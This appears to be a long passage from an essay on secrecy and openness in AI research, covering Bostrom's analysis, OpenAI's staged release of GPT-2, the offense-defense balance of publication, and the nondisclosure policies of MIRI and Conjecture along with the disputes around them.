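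Finally, Sutskever supposes that an unscrupulous person has access to an overwhelming amount of hardware. OpenAI later said it realised in early 2017 that human-level AI would require vast computing power, and that it would need billions of dollars a year. Very few people can spend that much, so Dr. Amoral is more likely to be a company or a government than an individual, and companies and governments can hire scientists to rediscover what others withhold. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, also connected the speed of takeoff to the scale of computing that human-level AI would need, and wanted the public to oppose secret, large-scale AI projects. If only large projects can build dangerous AI, secrecy also hides the projects that most need watching.

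The cost of hardware gives less protection when a developer publishes a trained model, because anyone who downloads it doesn't have to pay to train it. Sutskever wrote only about sharing the science, but the dispute over GPT-2 was mostly about releasing a trained model.

Even if all these assumptions hold, secrecy is the better choice only if a monopoly on AI is less dangerous than a careless rival. Alexander dismisses the danger of monopoly rather quickly. He expects governments to break up a company that grows too strong, and he would accept Google ruling the world if the alternative was extinction. Bostrom takes the danger more seriously but doubts Altman's remedy. Many AIs built from the same published code might share the same flaw, and nothing guarantees that they would protect people from one another. He notes that competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid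 species.

### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

Bostrom's paper was, as far as he knew, the first academic work on the subject. Hassabis was among those who commented on it. Bostrom treats openness as several separate choices, so a laboratory can publish its safety methods while keeping its code private, or announce its goals without disclosing its results.

| What a laboratory shares | Bostrom's view | Main reasons |
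|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the near term, doubtful near the end of a race | Useful applications spread faster, but rivals catch up with the leader |
| Data | Much the same as for code and science | Some data would also expose users' private information |
| Safety techniques | Good, if they reveal little else | Outsiders can find mistakes and add their own work |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
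| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to hurry |

Bostrom's main worry about sharing code and science is that it narrows the gap between competitors. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front. The leader then cannot pause to test a safety method without losing its lead. Having more laboratories near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applies this reasoning to OpenAI, arguing that its published results made it easier to create new rivals to DeepMind, some of which might care less about safety.

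In a footnote Bostrom gives a small model of how publication helps small groups, which he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes $k$ key ideas, and that one researcher finds any given idea at a rate of $r$ per year. After $y$ years, the probabilities that a lone researcher and a team of $n$ have found that idea are

$$p = 1-e^{-ry} \quad\text{and}\quad q = 1-e^{-rny}.$$

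If nobody publishes, each side must find all $k$ ideas by itself, so the team is $(q/p)^k$ times as likely to succeed as the individual. With a team of ten and $ry = 0.1$, a lone researcher has about a 10 per cent chance of finding each idea and the team has about a 63 per cent chance. If success takes five ideas, the team is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed, but less than seven times as likely if other people have published four of them. Openness thus gives a small group a real chance of finishing first, if it also has the hardware.

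But Bostrom also says that outsiders can help. Developers get more objective feedback about whether an AI works than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outside critics may therefore improve safety more than performance. He adds that a group of unusually altruistic developers might do better without outsiders, but warns that most groups will think they are unusually altruistic.

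His conclusion also depends on whose welfare counts. Almost 1 per cent of the world's people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want advanced AI's benefits soon, and openness probably speeds up its development a little. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care more about avoiding extinction, and so about whether the leader in a race is far enough ahead to slow down.

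Bostrom considers a plan much like Sutskever's, in which a laboratory starts out open and closes later. If advanced AI is a long way off, whatever the laboratory publishes now would have spread anyway by the time it matters, so early openness does little harm. But the plan undermines one of the main reasons for openness, which is to reassure people who fear that one group will monopolise AI. They cannot rely on a promise to share from a laboratory that can stop whenever it likes.

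### The staged release of GPT-2

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety and policy research to become more important. This division roughly matches Bostrom's view of what to share and what to hold back. In the same year, MIRI decided to keep its research private by default.

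OpenAI acted on the forecast on 14 February 2019. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

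The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released a paper and a much smaller version with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million), but kept back the larger versions, the training code and the data. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

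The announcement's reasoning is the same as Bostrom's, though it does not use the term "information hazard". OpenAI treated the weights and the code as a data hazard but did not hide the idea. The paper described the method, and the sample texts showed that it worked.

In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and gave selected partners the two larger ones. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the one it was releasing. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, calls this approach "staged release" and explains that the time between releases allowed people to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

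The partners' early results gave some support for caution. In a study by researchers at Cornell University, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI also reported that software for detecting machine-written text was only about 90 to 95 per cent accurate, and that a practical system would need at least 99.9 per cent. For example, if machines wrote 1 per cent of a website's million posts, a detector that misjudged 5 per cent of posts of either kind would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. About five in six of the flagged posts would be by people.

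### Copies and evidence of misuse

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet released a full-sized copy, and some other developers had adopted staged release for their own models. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible.

Soon afterwards, two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. The students, who had never worked on language models, adapted the code of Grover, a model that researchers in Seattle had built to write and detect fake news. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most of the texts they tried. They argued that a malicious group could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written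 text.

Connor Leahy, who later co-founded the AI company Conjecture, had also made a copy of GPT-2 but decided not to release it. In *Addendum* he explains that his model, though weaker than OpenAI's, might save someone else much of the work of training a better one. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes undocumented technical problems that he had to solve by trial and error, so withholding the code probably slowed people down a little.

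Leahy's restraint made no difference once the Brown students had published. When many people can each act alone, a harmful act happens if even one of them is too optimistic about its effects, so harmful acts happen too often. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The students did not necessarily misjudge the risk, but if their release had been a disaster, the caution of every other group would not have prevented it.

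In November OpenAI released the full model. Larger language models had appeared since August, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give others a complete example of staged release to learn from. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done so. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already available, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that GPT-2 could be misused by training it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

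The lack of known misuse is weak evidence, since machine-written text is hard to detect and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. It could also mean either that the delay gave people time to prepare or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second seems more likely, because the Brown copy had been public for more than two months by then without causing any known harm. The delay also kept most researchers from testing the full model for bias or checking OpenAI's results, and the Brown team tried several times to ask about details of the evaluation without success.

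### Critics and defenders

Many academics who worked on language disliked the decision from the start. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) listed their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only for publicity. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton called the decision either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Oren Etzioni's criticism was milder. He ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had helped build Grover and also released it in stages. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

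The complaint about publicity is partly justified. If OpenAI wanted to keep spammers from noticing a new tool, announcing that the tool was too dangerous to release was a poor way to do it and created an attention hazard. But OpenAI also wanted other researchers to discuss what they should publish, and it could not have started that discussion without publicity.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI. It answered the common objection that society had coped with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the company on other grounds, telling MIT Technology Review that people will need examples of how to handle high-stakes research if they ever build human-level AI, and that someone has to create those examples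 if none exist.

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) traces such disputes to different beliefs about how great the risks are, whether withholding a result reduces them, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. This helps explain why the two sides did not answer each other's arguments. Most critics were addressing whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous, while Clark's case depended on future systems and would hold even if GPT-2 was harmless. One weakness of his case is that a false alarm about a harmless model may make people less willing to believe the next warning.

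Whittlestone and Ovadya also observe that researchers were never as open as they liked to think. Most left out some of what was needed to reproduce their work, often for practical or commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established procedures for deciding what to release, partly so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. OpenAI consulted widely about GPT-2, but it alone decided what to release.

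### When does publication help the attacker?

OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where it is used by people who report software flaws. Its critics cited another idea from the same field, that "security through obscurity" does not work. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that people who report flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness, as in information security.

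Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when this comparison holds. They consider only whether publishing a result increases or reduces its misuse, not the other benefits of open science.

Publication most helps attackers who can use the knowledge but would not have obtained it otherwise. Shevlane and Dafoe place them in a "Goldilocks zone" between very capable attackers, who could discover the same thing themselves, and incompetent ones, who could do nothing with it. Who falls in that zone depends on what researchers publish. A new insight mainly helps experts who had not quite reached it, and code helps people with less skill. Trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model, such as a spammer who could run GPT-2 but did not have $50,000 to make his own.

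Defenders also gain only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. A good defence must exist, someone must have the resources to find it, and it must be cheap enough to spread. Software often meets these conditions. A programmer can usually repair a flaw completely within weeks, and computers install the repair automatically. Attackers may well find the same flaw themselves, so keeping it secret does not protect users for long.

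In some fields, publishing a discovery does little to help people defend against its misuse. In 2003 a computer scientist published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and one of its locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in every affected building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better protection against a nuclear attack.

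Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI is often closer to the locks than to the software, because much of its misuse exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone to obtain money. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up and which no programmer can patch. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and checking every telephone call would be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe also expect that some defenders, such as Facebook, have enough experts to find the relevant ideas without publications. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

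They reject the argument that a result will soon come out anyway, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for people writing a norm for everyone, but less helpful to a single laboratory that cannot bind the others, as Szilard found when Joliot published. OpenAI could reasonably want every group to hold back full-sized models, but withholding its own stopped protecting anyone once the Brown students had released theirs.

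### What researchers thought

In September and October 2019, while the full model was still unreleased, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about publication in a survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They wrote to 3,030 people with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey.

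Of these respondents, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should review work before publication if it might do harm, 20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat. Zhang and colleagues described such review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, so supporters did not necessarily want institutions to have the power to block papers. When asked how openly researchers should share various parts of their work, 84 per cent said a high-level description of the methods must always be public, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model.

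OpenAI had described its method but withheld its model, so it broke no rule that most of these researchers supported. However, the figures do not show that most of them approved, since many thought researchers should be encouraged to share models even if they were not required to. The respondents may also not be representative, because the response rate was low and they were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities.

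The survey also found that researchers trusted OpenAI to develop AI in the public interest more than they trusted most technology companies, but less than they trusted scientific associations that had no product to sell. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had said it would become a "capped-profit" company, a mixture of a business and a non-profit. This gave outsiders another reason to want someone else to help decide what it should withhold.

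### What anyone can download now

Cost did not remain an obstacle for long. By June 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), and anyone could download much larger models. The best open-weight models of 2026, whose developers publish the weights, are only some months behind the best models that companies keep to themselves. These open-weight models can write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, while GPT-2 could only continue a piece of text and often needed several tries to do that well.

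Developers now publish the weights of far more capable models than the one OpenAI withheld in 2019. GPT-2's quiet reception is weak evidence of whether they are right to do so, because a model that writes plausible spam could do much less harm than one that can also break into a computer network. A staged release would still give developers some time to watch for problems before they publish the full model's weights, which they cannot take back. OpenAI, meanwhile, became more secretive, and when it released GPT-4 in 2023 it did not disclose the model's size or training method.

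## MIRI's policy of not disclosing research by default

About three months before OpenAI withheld GPT-2, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. Unlike OpenAI, which described GPT-2 publicly, MIRI would not describe what it withheld. Yudkowsky and two others founded this American non-profit in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment instead.

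### The announcement

In a post that November, MIRI (2018) called its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Staff therefore had to justify publishing a result, whereas Navaie would have researchers justify keeping it secret.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, signed the post, though several colleagues helped write it. He said he was only trying to convey how he thought about the decision, not to give an argument that would persuade any rational person in his position.

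The new policy covered, among other things, a research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Developers build most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its output. The resulting system may work well, but nobody fully understands how. Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein wanted a different foundation that would let people understand and direct an AI's thinking. They wrote software to test their intuitions, but they did not expect it to do anything practical soon, even something as simple as recognizing pictures of cats.

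Soares wanted this work to produce "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten he was confused about infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700, but by twenty he no longer was, because he had learned the clear concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought that researchers, including himself, were still confused in this way about what it means to aim an AI at a goal.

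### Could alignment research make AI more capable?

Soares feared that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared two pieces of mathematics to explain when a theory would do this.

Soares's harmless example is interval arithmetic. Computers round most numbers, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded answer. For the square root of 2 it might give 1.41 and 1.42, so the user knows how large the error can be. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, Soares wanted to spread them as widely as possible once they were easy to explain, so that AI developers would adopt them.

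His other example was probability theory. The people who invented machine learning relied on it heavily, although the theory alone is not enough to recognise a cat, and a programmer can build a system that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. An insight about alignment might likewise start new lines of capabilities research years after publication. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance what an insight would lead to, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

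Soares accepted that publishing would be safer if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anybody's capabilities research. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close human-level AI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

This is an information hazard argument in Bostrom's sense, and mostly concerns what he calls idea hazards. It is also very general, since almost any basic research might have unexpected uses. Soares did not estimate how likely a harmful use was or describe how one might come about, though describing it might itself have been hazardous. His argument is a good reason to examine a result before publishing it, but to justify withholding most results, he would also need to show that secrecy would prevent harm. Other people might find the same things independently,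 which weakens the case for secrecy, but Soares mentioned this possibility only as a source of wasted effort, since they would be repeating MIRI's work.

### Reasons that would apply to harmless research

The rest of MIRI's case was mainly about helping its researchers work productively. Soares reported that many researchers, himself included, flinched away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through, which took a lot of effort. MIRI had tried closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group without a long review. The researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea straight away and wait to consider its dangers until they wanted to make it public.

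This reason depends partly on researchers fearing a hazard, but the hazard does not have to be real. Soares wrote that MIRI benefited even when the fears later seemed paranoid or silly. The only evidence was the researchers' own impressions, though it is plausible that people think better when they do not have to censor themselves. Even so, this reason supports less secrecy than MIRI adopted, because people can speak freely in private if they trust that their work will be reviewed before any publication, even if the reviewers then release nearly everything.

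Writing for outsiders also takes time, and Soares wanted his staff to spend that time on research without feeling pressure to defend half-formed intuitions. He pointed out that scientists have often done early work in isolation and many start-up founders found it useful to work in secret, though he did not consider this a major reason. This reasoning explains why MIRI might write fewer papers, but not why it should refuse to show rough notes to someone who asks.

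Soares also thought that outsiders would lose little from the policy. His example was logical induction, MIRI's published method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. MIRI's staff had worried before releasing it that it might be dangerous, but practical AI researchers did not use it and often misunderstood why MIRI cared about it.

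Soares compared MIRI's unfinished work to the notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could express it only in hundreds of pages of detailed observations. Most scientists could skip these and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. But the comparison works better as an argument for publishing because, as Soares himself says, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had shown his work only to colleagues in his laboratory, one of them would have had to do what Maxwell did.

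This reason is also hard to reconcile with the fear of helping capabilities research. If AI researchers cannot use MIRI's early results, they cannot easily use them to advance capabilities. Soares could answer that the danger would come five or ten years later, after others had built on the results. But outside alignment researchers would also need those years to build on them, so they would lose more from the secrecy than he suggests.

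### The costs Soares expected

Soares conceded that the policy would have serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, with fewer chances to try working with them. Scientists elsewhere could give less feedback, and donors would struggle to tell whether the research was worth funding. Keeping secrets would also take effort and cause social friction. The later MIRI released a result, the less time other people would have to build on it. A few researchers outside MIRI were working on the same problems, and Soares acknowledged that the policy would do real harm to these collaborations. He invited the researchers to get in touch or apply for a job.

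Soares hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, but he expected most of the policy's other drawbacks to take full effect. These drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and less interest in outreach, so they seemed bearable. On the whole, Soares expected the policy to make research significantly faster.

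The post was also a recruitment notice. Soares asked programmers to join work that he and his colleagues thought had a significant chance of improving humanity's odds of survival, but he told them that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. Most applicants therefore had to decide largely on trust.

### What came of the research

Two years later, MIRI (2020) reported that the programme had made limited progress. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue with it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They were also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work.

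This failure does not refute the policy. Soares had predicted that research would go faster in private than in public, but nobody ran the same programme in public for comparison. Attempts to replace the foundations of a field usually fail whether or not the researchers publish. The policy could also have prevented harm, because even an unsuccessful attempt to make AI controllable might contain an idea that makes AI more capable.

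But the lack of any known harm does not show that the policy was right either, since the ideas may never have been dangerous. Outside critics, whom Kantrowitz thought essential for correcting mistakes, might have found a flaw in the theory earlier, or at least helped Soares work out which of his three explanations was right. Some AI safety writers think that talk of infohazards makes this problem worse by encouraging the belief that a few gifted people can solve a scientific field by themselves.

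The predicted difficulty with donors does not appear in the figures for 2020. MIRI received more than $6 million that year, about two-thirds of it from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser. Secrecy did not stop large donors from supporting MIRI, though it might have received more if it had published more.

Outsiders still cannot tell whether most of the work this money paid for was dangerous, original or any good. MIRI said that the bulk of its other research was private too, and that its published work was not representative. The published work included MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for thinking about agents. Someone starting a similar project today cannot find out whether MIRI has already tried it and, if so, where it went wrong.

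### From private research to public campaigning

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. In 2023 it made policy and communications its priorities, and it now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and they had found that the public and politicians took warnings about extinction more seriously than expected. MIRI continued to do alignment research, but on a smaller scale.

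MIRI once kept its own research private to avoid speeding up AI. It now asks governments to restrict everyone's research for much the same reason, and it has to do this publicly because it needs to persuade people. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its writers and analysts have started AI StopWatch, a channel for news about AI, and its technical governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. In the autumn of 2026 MIRI was also giving away 1,000 electronic copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and circulating a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI. Scher, who studied how inspectors could enforce international limits on AI research, also writes for MIRI.

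### Secrecy among colleagues

MIRI had become secretive before it announced a policy. Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017 and later argued that talk of infohazards often points to a conflict of interest, described the change in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a related non-profit that ran workshops on reasoning.) Her account is a personal recollection written about four years after the events, when she had come to disagree with MIRI's leaders.

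Taylor says that in 2017 many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, and that she learned almost nothing about them. Managers told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, researchers were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

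If she remembers this correctly, the rule worked against the best of Soares's later reasons for secrecy. He wanted researchers to share half-formed ideas with colleagues before worrying about the public. Researchers who cannot ask what their colleagues are working on have less chance to share such ideas, and an executive has to guess which of them could help each other.

She also says that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. They told her that a serious conversation about this among people in their circle would make AI come sooner and so increase the danger. This worry has some basis, because a careful forecast has to discuss what is still missing, which might show other researchers what to work on. But others were already discussing the question. Taylor recalls a prominent researcher telling people at a conference in early 2017 that human-level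 AI was 5 to 15 years away. She doubted that it was close, so her post would hardly have encouraged anyone to race. It would, however, have contradicted her employers, who believed that AI might come soon. They were therefore not neutral judges of the post's danger, whether or not they had this in mind.

Taylor published similar forecasting work after she left and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. MIRI later discussed the subject openly too, publishing the results of a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023. The median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in nine years. By the time of the poll, ChatGPT had made rapid progress in AI obvious, so there was much less to keep secret.

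### What her former colleagues and others replied

Soares believed that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he thought she had misunderstood several conversations. As he recalled, some researchers had asked to work in private, and the staff then argued about what this privacy should cover. Everyone accepted that a project's leader could keep its results and direction private. It was less clear whether the names of the people working on it were also secret, since revealing them might expose other projects. To keep the discussion from repeating itself, he told people to come to him if they were having trouble. Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the rule announced at a meeting, and that she had complained about it. She added that MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

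A former colleague who was at MIRI for almost exactly the same period as Taylor agreed that it had become more secretive. He thought this had less to do with beliefs about when AI would arrive than with the race between DeepMind and OpenAI, since companies were putting every new advance to use immediately. But he did not recall anyone telling him that he could not know, even roughly, what others were doing. He saw nothing sinister in the leaders' efforts to convince people that AI might come soon, because they sincerely believed it. A harsher critic concluded, after several corrections, that Taylor's paraphrases of other people were more likely to be wrong than right.

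The accounts agree that MIRI restricted information in 2017 and that its staff discussed how much to restrict. They disagree about whether there was a general rule against asking. Perhaps an informal suggestion sounded like an order to someone who was already uneasy.

Taylor also claimed that the secrecy contributed to a mental health crisis she had after leaving. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed this explanation in a comment under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. He attributed the crisis much more to a circle of friends who were hostile to MIRI, though he admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all his points. Taylor replied that events at work had troubled her before she got to know that circle well, and that secrecy was one cause among several. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement, but it matters little for the question of secrecy, because Alexander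 was disputing what had harmed her, and he later wrote that he knew nothing about the climate at MIRI.

Taylor wrote her account after reading a former member's description of Leverage Research, another organisation in the San Francisco area. She thought that most of what people criticised at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. A commenter who had talked to many people about Leverage objected to the comparison, having found that secrecy and fear of leaks were drastically greater there. The same commenter still thought that some of MIRI's leaders had underestimated the downsides of their own secrecy.

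### Need to know

Several commenters defended secrecy between colleagues in general. Armies and intelligence agencies tell their staff only what they need for their work, and the commenters pointed out that this need not imply distrust, since anyone may reveal a secret by accident. Another commenter noted that an organisation may have to adopt such rules before it has any dangerous secrets, because afterwards it could be too late.

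Taylor replied that the rule she remembered protected very little because it hid only who was working on secret projects. A rival could hardly reconstruct an idea about AI from a list of names. MIRI could have let its researchers say that they were on a secret project without saying which one. She has a point, although a foreign intelligence service might use such a list to choose whom to spy on.

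The comparison with intelligence agencies also leaves out outside oversight. In the United States, congressional committees can inspect many of the agencies' secrets, though imperfectly. A small non-profit has a board of directors but usually no outsider with the power to examine its research. Working under such rules is also hard on employees. One commenter who had done classified work for an American company believed that anyone who admitted to money troubles or poor mental health risked losing their security clearance, so people had a reason to hide their problems.

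### How secrecy hides its own justification

Taylor's main criticism, in a second 2021 post, *Occupational Infohazards*, is that MIRI asked a lot of its employees and donors on the basis of extraordinary claims about its importance, but withheld the information they needed to evaluate those claims as dangerous. They couldn't judge whether it was dangerous without seeing it. She calls this a "self-obscuring process" and says that in effect it required people to submit to the leaders' personal authority. This criticism would stand even if she had misremembered some conversations.

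Suppose that a director tells a researcher that a colleague's result is too dangerous to share. She will not see the result whether he is right or it is worthless and he is mistaken or bluffing, so his silence should not change her opinion. She can still consider how reliable he has been and ask other people, but a rule against asking colleagues about their work greatly limits what she can learn from others. If she also feels unable to criticise the secrecy, she may never learn that others share her doubts. One commenter who had worked with the same people as Taylor wrote that people the commenter respected had decided that the world would end very soon, and had made it extremely difficult for anyone else to check their reasoning.

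A paint manufacturer whose secret commercial process is worthless will eventually fail to make cheap paint. MIRI did not expect its research to produce anything practical for years, so researchers and donors could not wait for such results to judge it. Outsiders learned of the failure because Soares announced it himself, which speaks well of his honesty but also shows how much they depended on it.

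Secrecy can also make honest people misunderstand each other. Taylor recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed for human-level AI were probably already available and somebody only had to put them together. By her account, he would not name the pieces because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work them out herself. She came to believe that she was expected to pretend to have dangerous knowledge to join an inner circle, which resembles Kantrowitz's description of insiders who gain status from secrets. Soares replied that he had never claimed to have identified any such pieces, and that he had said in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in print. Taylor added his denial to her post but still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time. Because Soares might have been hiding something, she could not easily tell whether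 he was hinting or guessing. In an open organisation she could have asked what he meant and expected a full answer.

People can sometimes prove that they have a secret without giving it away. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor cites mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries who kept their methods secret and used them to win public contests. She complains that MIRI's leaders did nothing similar, such as winning bets against people who disagreed with them. However, a convincing demonstration of a method of building AI could itself be a hazard.

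A defender of MIRI suggested relying on its leaders' public record, arguing that Yudkowsky had written enough to show that he understood alignment, so people could reasonably give him some trust about work they could not see. The defender admitted that this leaves a bad incentive, because people can claim private insight into a dangerous subject and nobody can hold them to account. Another commenter proposed a stricter rule, that outsiders should credit MIRI's leaders with hidden knowledge only as far as their published writing and reports from trusted people who have worked closely with them justify. This is sensible advice for a donor, who can give the money to somebody else, but less helpful to an employee whose managers expect her to keep quiet now.

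An employee in that position needs somebody who can see the material and does not answer to the people hiding it. The reviewer could read the research in confidence and report only whether secrecy was justified, much as the committee at IBBIS judges requests for the protein data without making the data public. Soares had mentioned possibly sharing particular findings with other closed research groups, but he meant this to put the findings to use, not to check MIRI's judgement. The programme that MIRI gave up as its main effort in 2020 would be a good one to review, since the reviewer could say whether any of its ideas still needed hiding.

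## Conjecture's policy and the duty to keep other researchers' secrets

MIRI gave its reasons for secrecy in 2018 but few details of how its staff should keep secrets. In July 2022 Conjecture, a London start-up working on alignment, published a full set of rules for doing so. Connor Leahy, who had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, founded the company in late 2021 with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. It raised $10 million from venture capitalists. Leahy had not always favoured secrecy. He had earlier helped to start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to build and release an open rival to OpenAI's models, according to *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All*, a newsletter profile by gcoleman86.

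### What Conjecture wanted to hide

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered only information that might speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It expressly excluded facts that would merely embarrass the company. This scope is far narrower than Bostrom's definition, so outsiders can tell which hazard Conjecture had in mind.

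Three of the company's five examples are unsurprising. Staff should not leak code that trains AI systems faster, a technique for doing so, or a theory that leads to one. The other two concern published techniques. Staff should not let outsiders know that Conjecture was using such a technique to train systems faster, or even that it was interested in one, because this would draw attention to the technique. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. But any technology company would rather not tell its rivals which published methods work, so an employee following these rules could not easily tell whether she was protecting the world or her employer's competitive advantage.

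### Secret, private and public

Staff could discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, which might include outsiders. They could discuss a private project with whole groups, such as everyone at another alignment organisation, but could not post about it on a forum. A public project was something "you could tell your mother". Conjecture preferred to make projects secret or public rather than private, because nobody can say exactly who belongs to a loose group.

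Conjecture kept the lists short because each additional person makes a leak more likely, and it illustrated the risk with numbers. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74 per cent. That falls to 21 per cent if each person has a 95 per cent chance, and to 4 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance.

Anyone could ask for a project to be made secret, and Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as a secret. To let somebody in, a member asked the project's leader and then gave the other members a chance to object. Leahy settled disagreements and could veto a newcomer everyone else had accepted.

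Ending the secrecy was harder, since a secret project became private only if Leahy and every member agreed. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering the alignment researchers Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as these outsiders. It advised against making public information secret again, since nobody can take back what others have read and the attempt might attract attention.

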